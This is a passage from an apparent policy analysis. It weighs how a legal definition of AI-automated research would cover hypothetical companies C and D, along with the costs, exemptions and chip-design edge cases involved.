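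The regulator could spend less by asking these companies only for records of how they use their chips, because C meets the activity criterion without any test of its ability. If collecting and checking the records cost $50,000 per company, the total would be $15 million a year. But some of the companies might be running harmless automated searches for better model settings, and they would face the same heavier duties as C. The regulator would have to examine those cases and grant exemptions, or the drafter would have to add another condition and risk excluding C again.

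The definition leaves out D, which is reasonable if legislators are worried about loss of control, because D doesn't let agents take over research. If they are worried about the speed of AI progress, the law should cover D.

To include D, the drafter would have to count chip design as AI research, lower the first-stage thresholds and add a different test, because software research tasks don't test a model's ability to draw chip layouts. The new test would have to measure how much the model improves chips, which might not be fully known until the chips were made. The wider definition could also cover ordinary design software, which chip engineers have used for decades to automate parts of their work.
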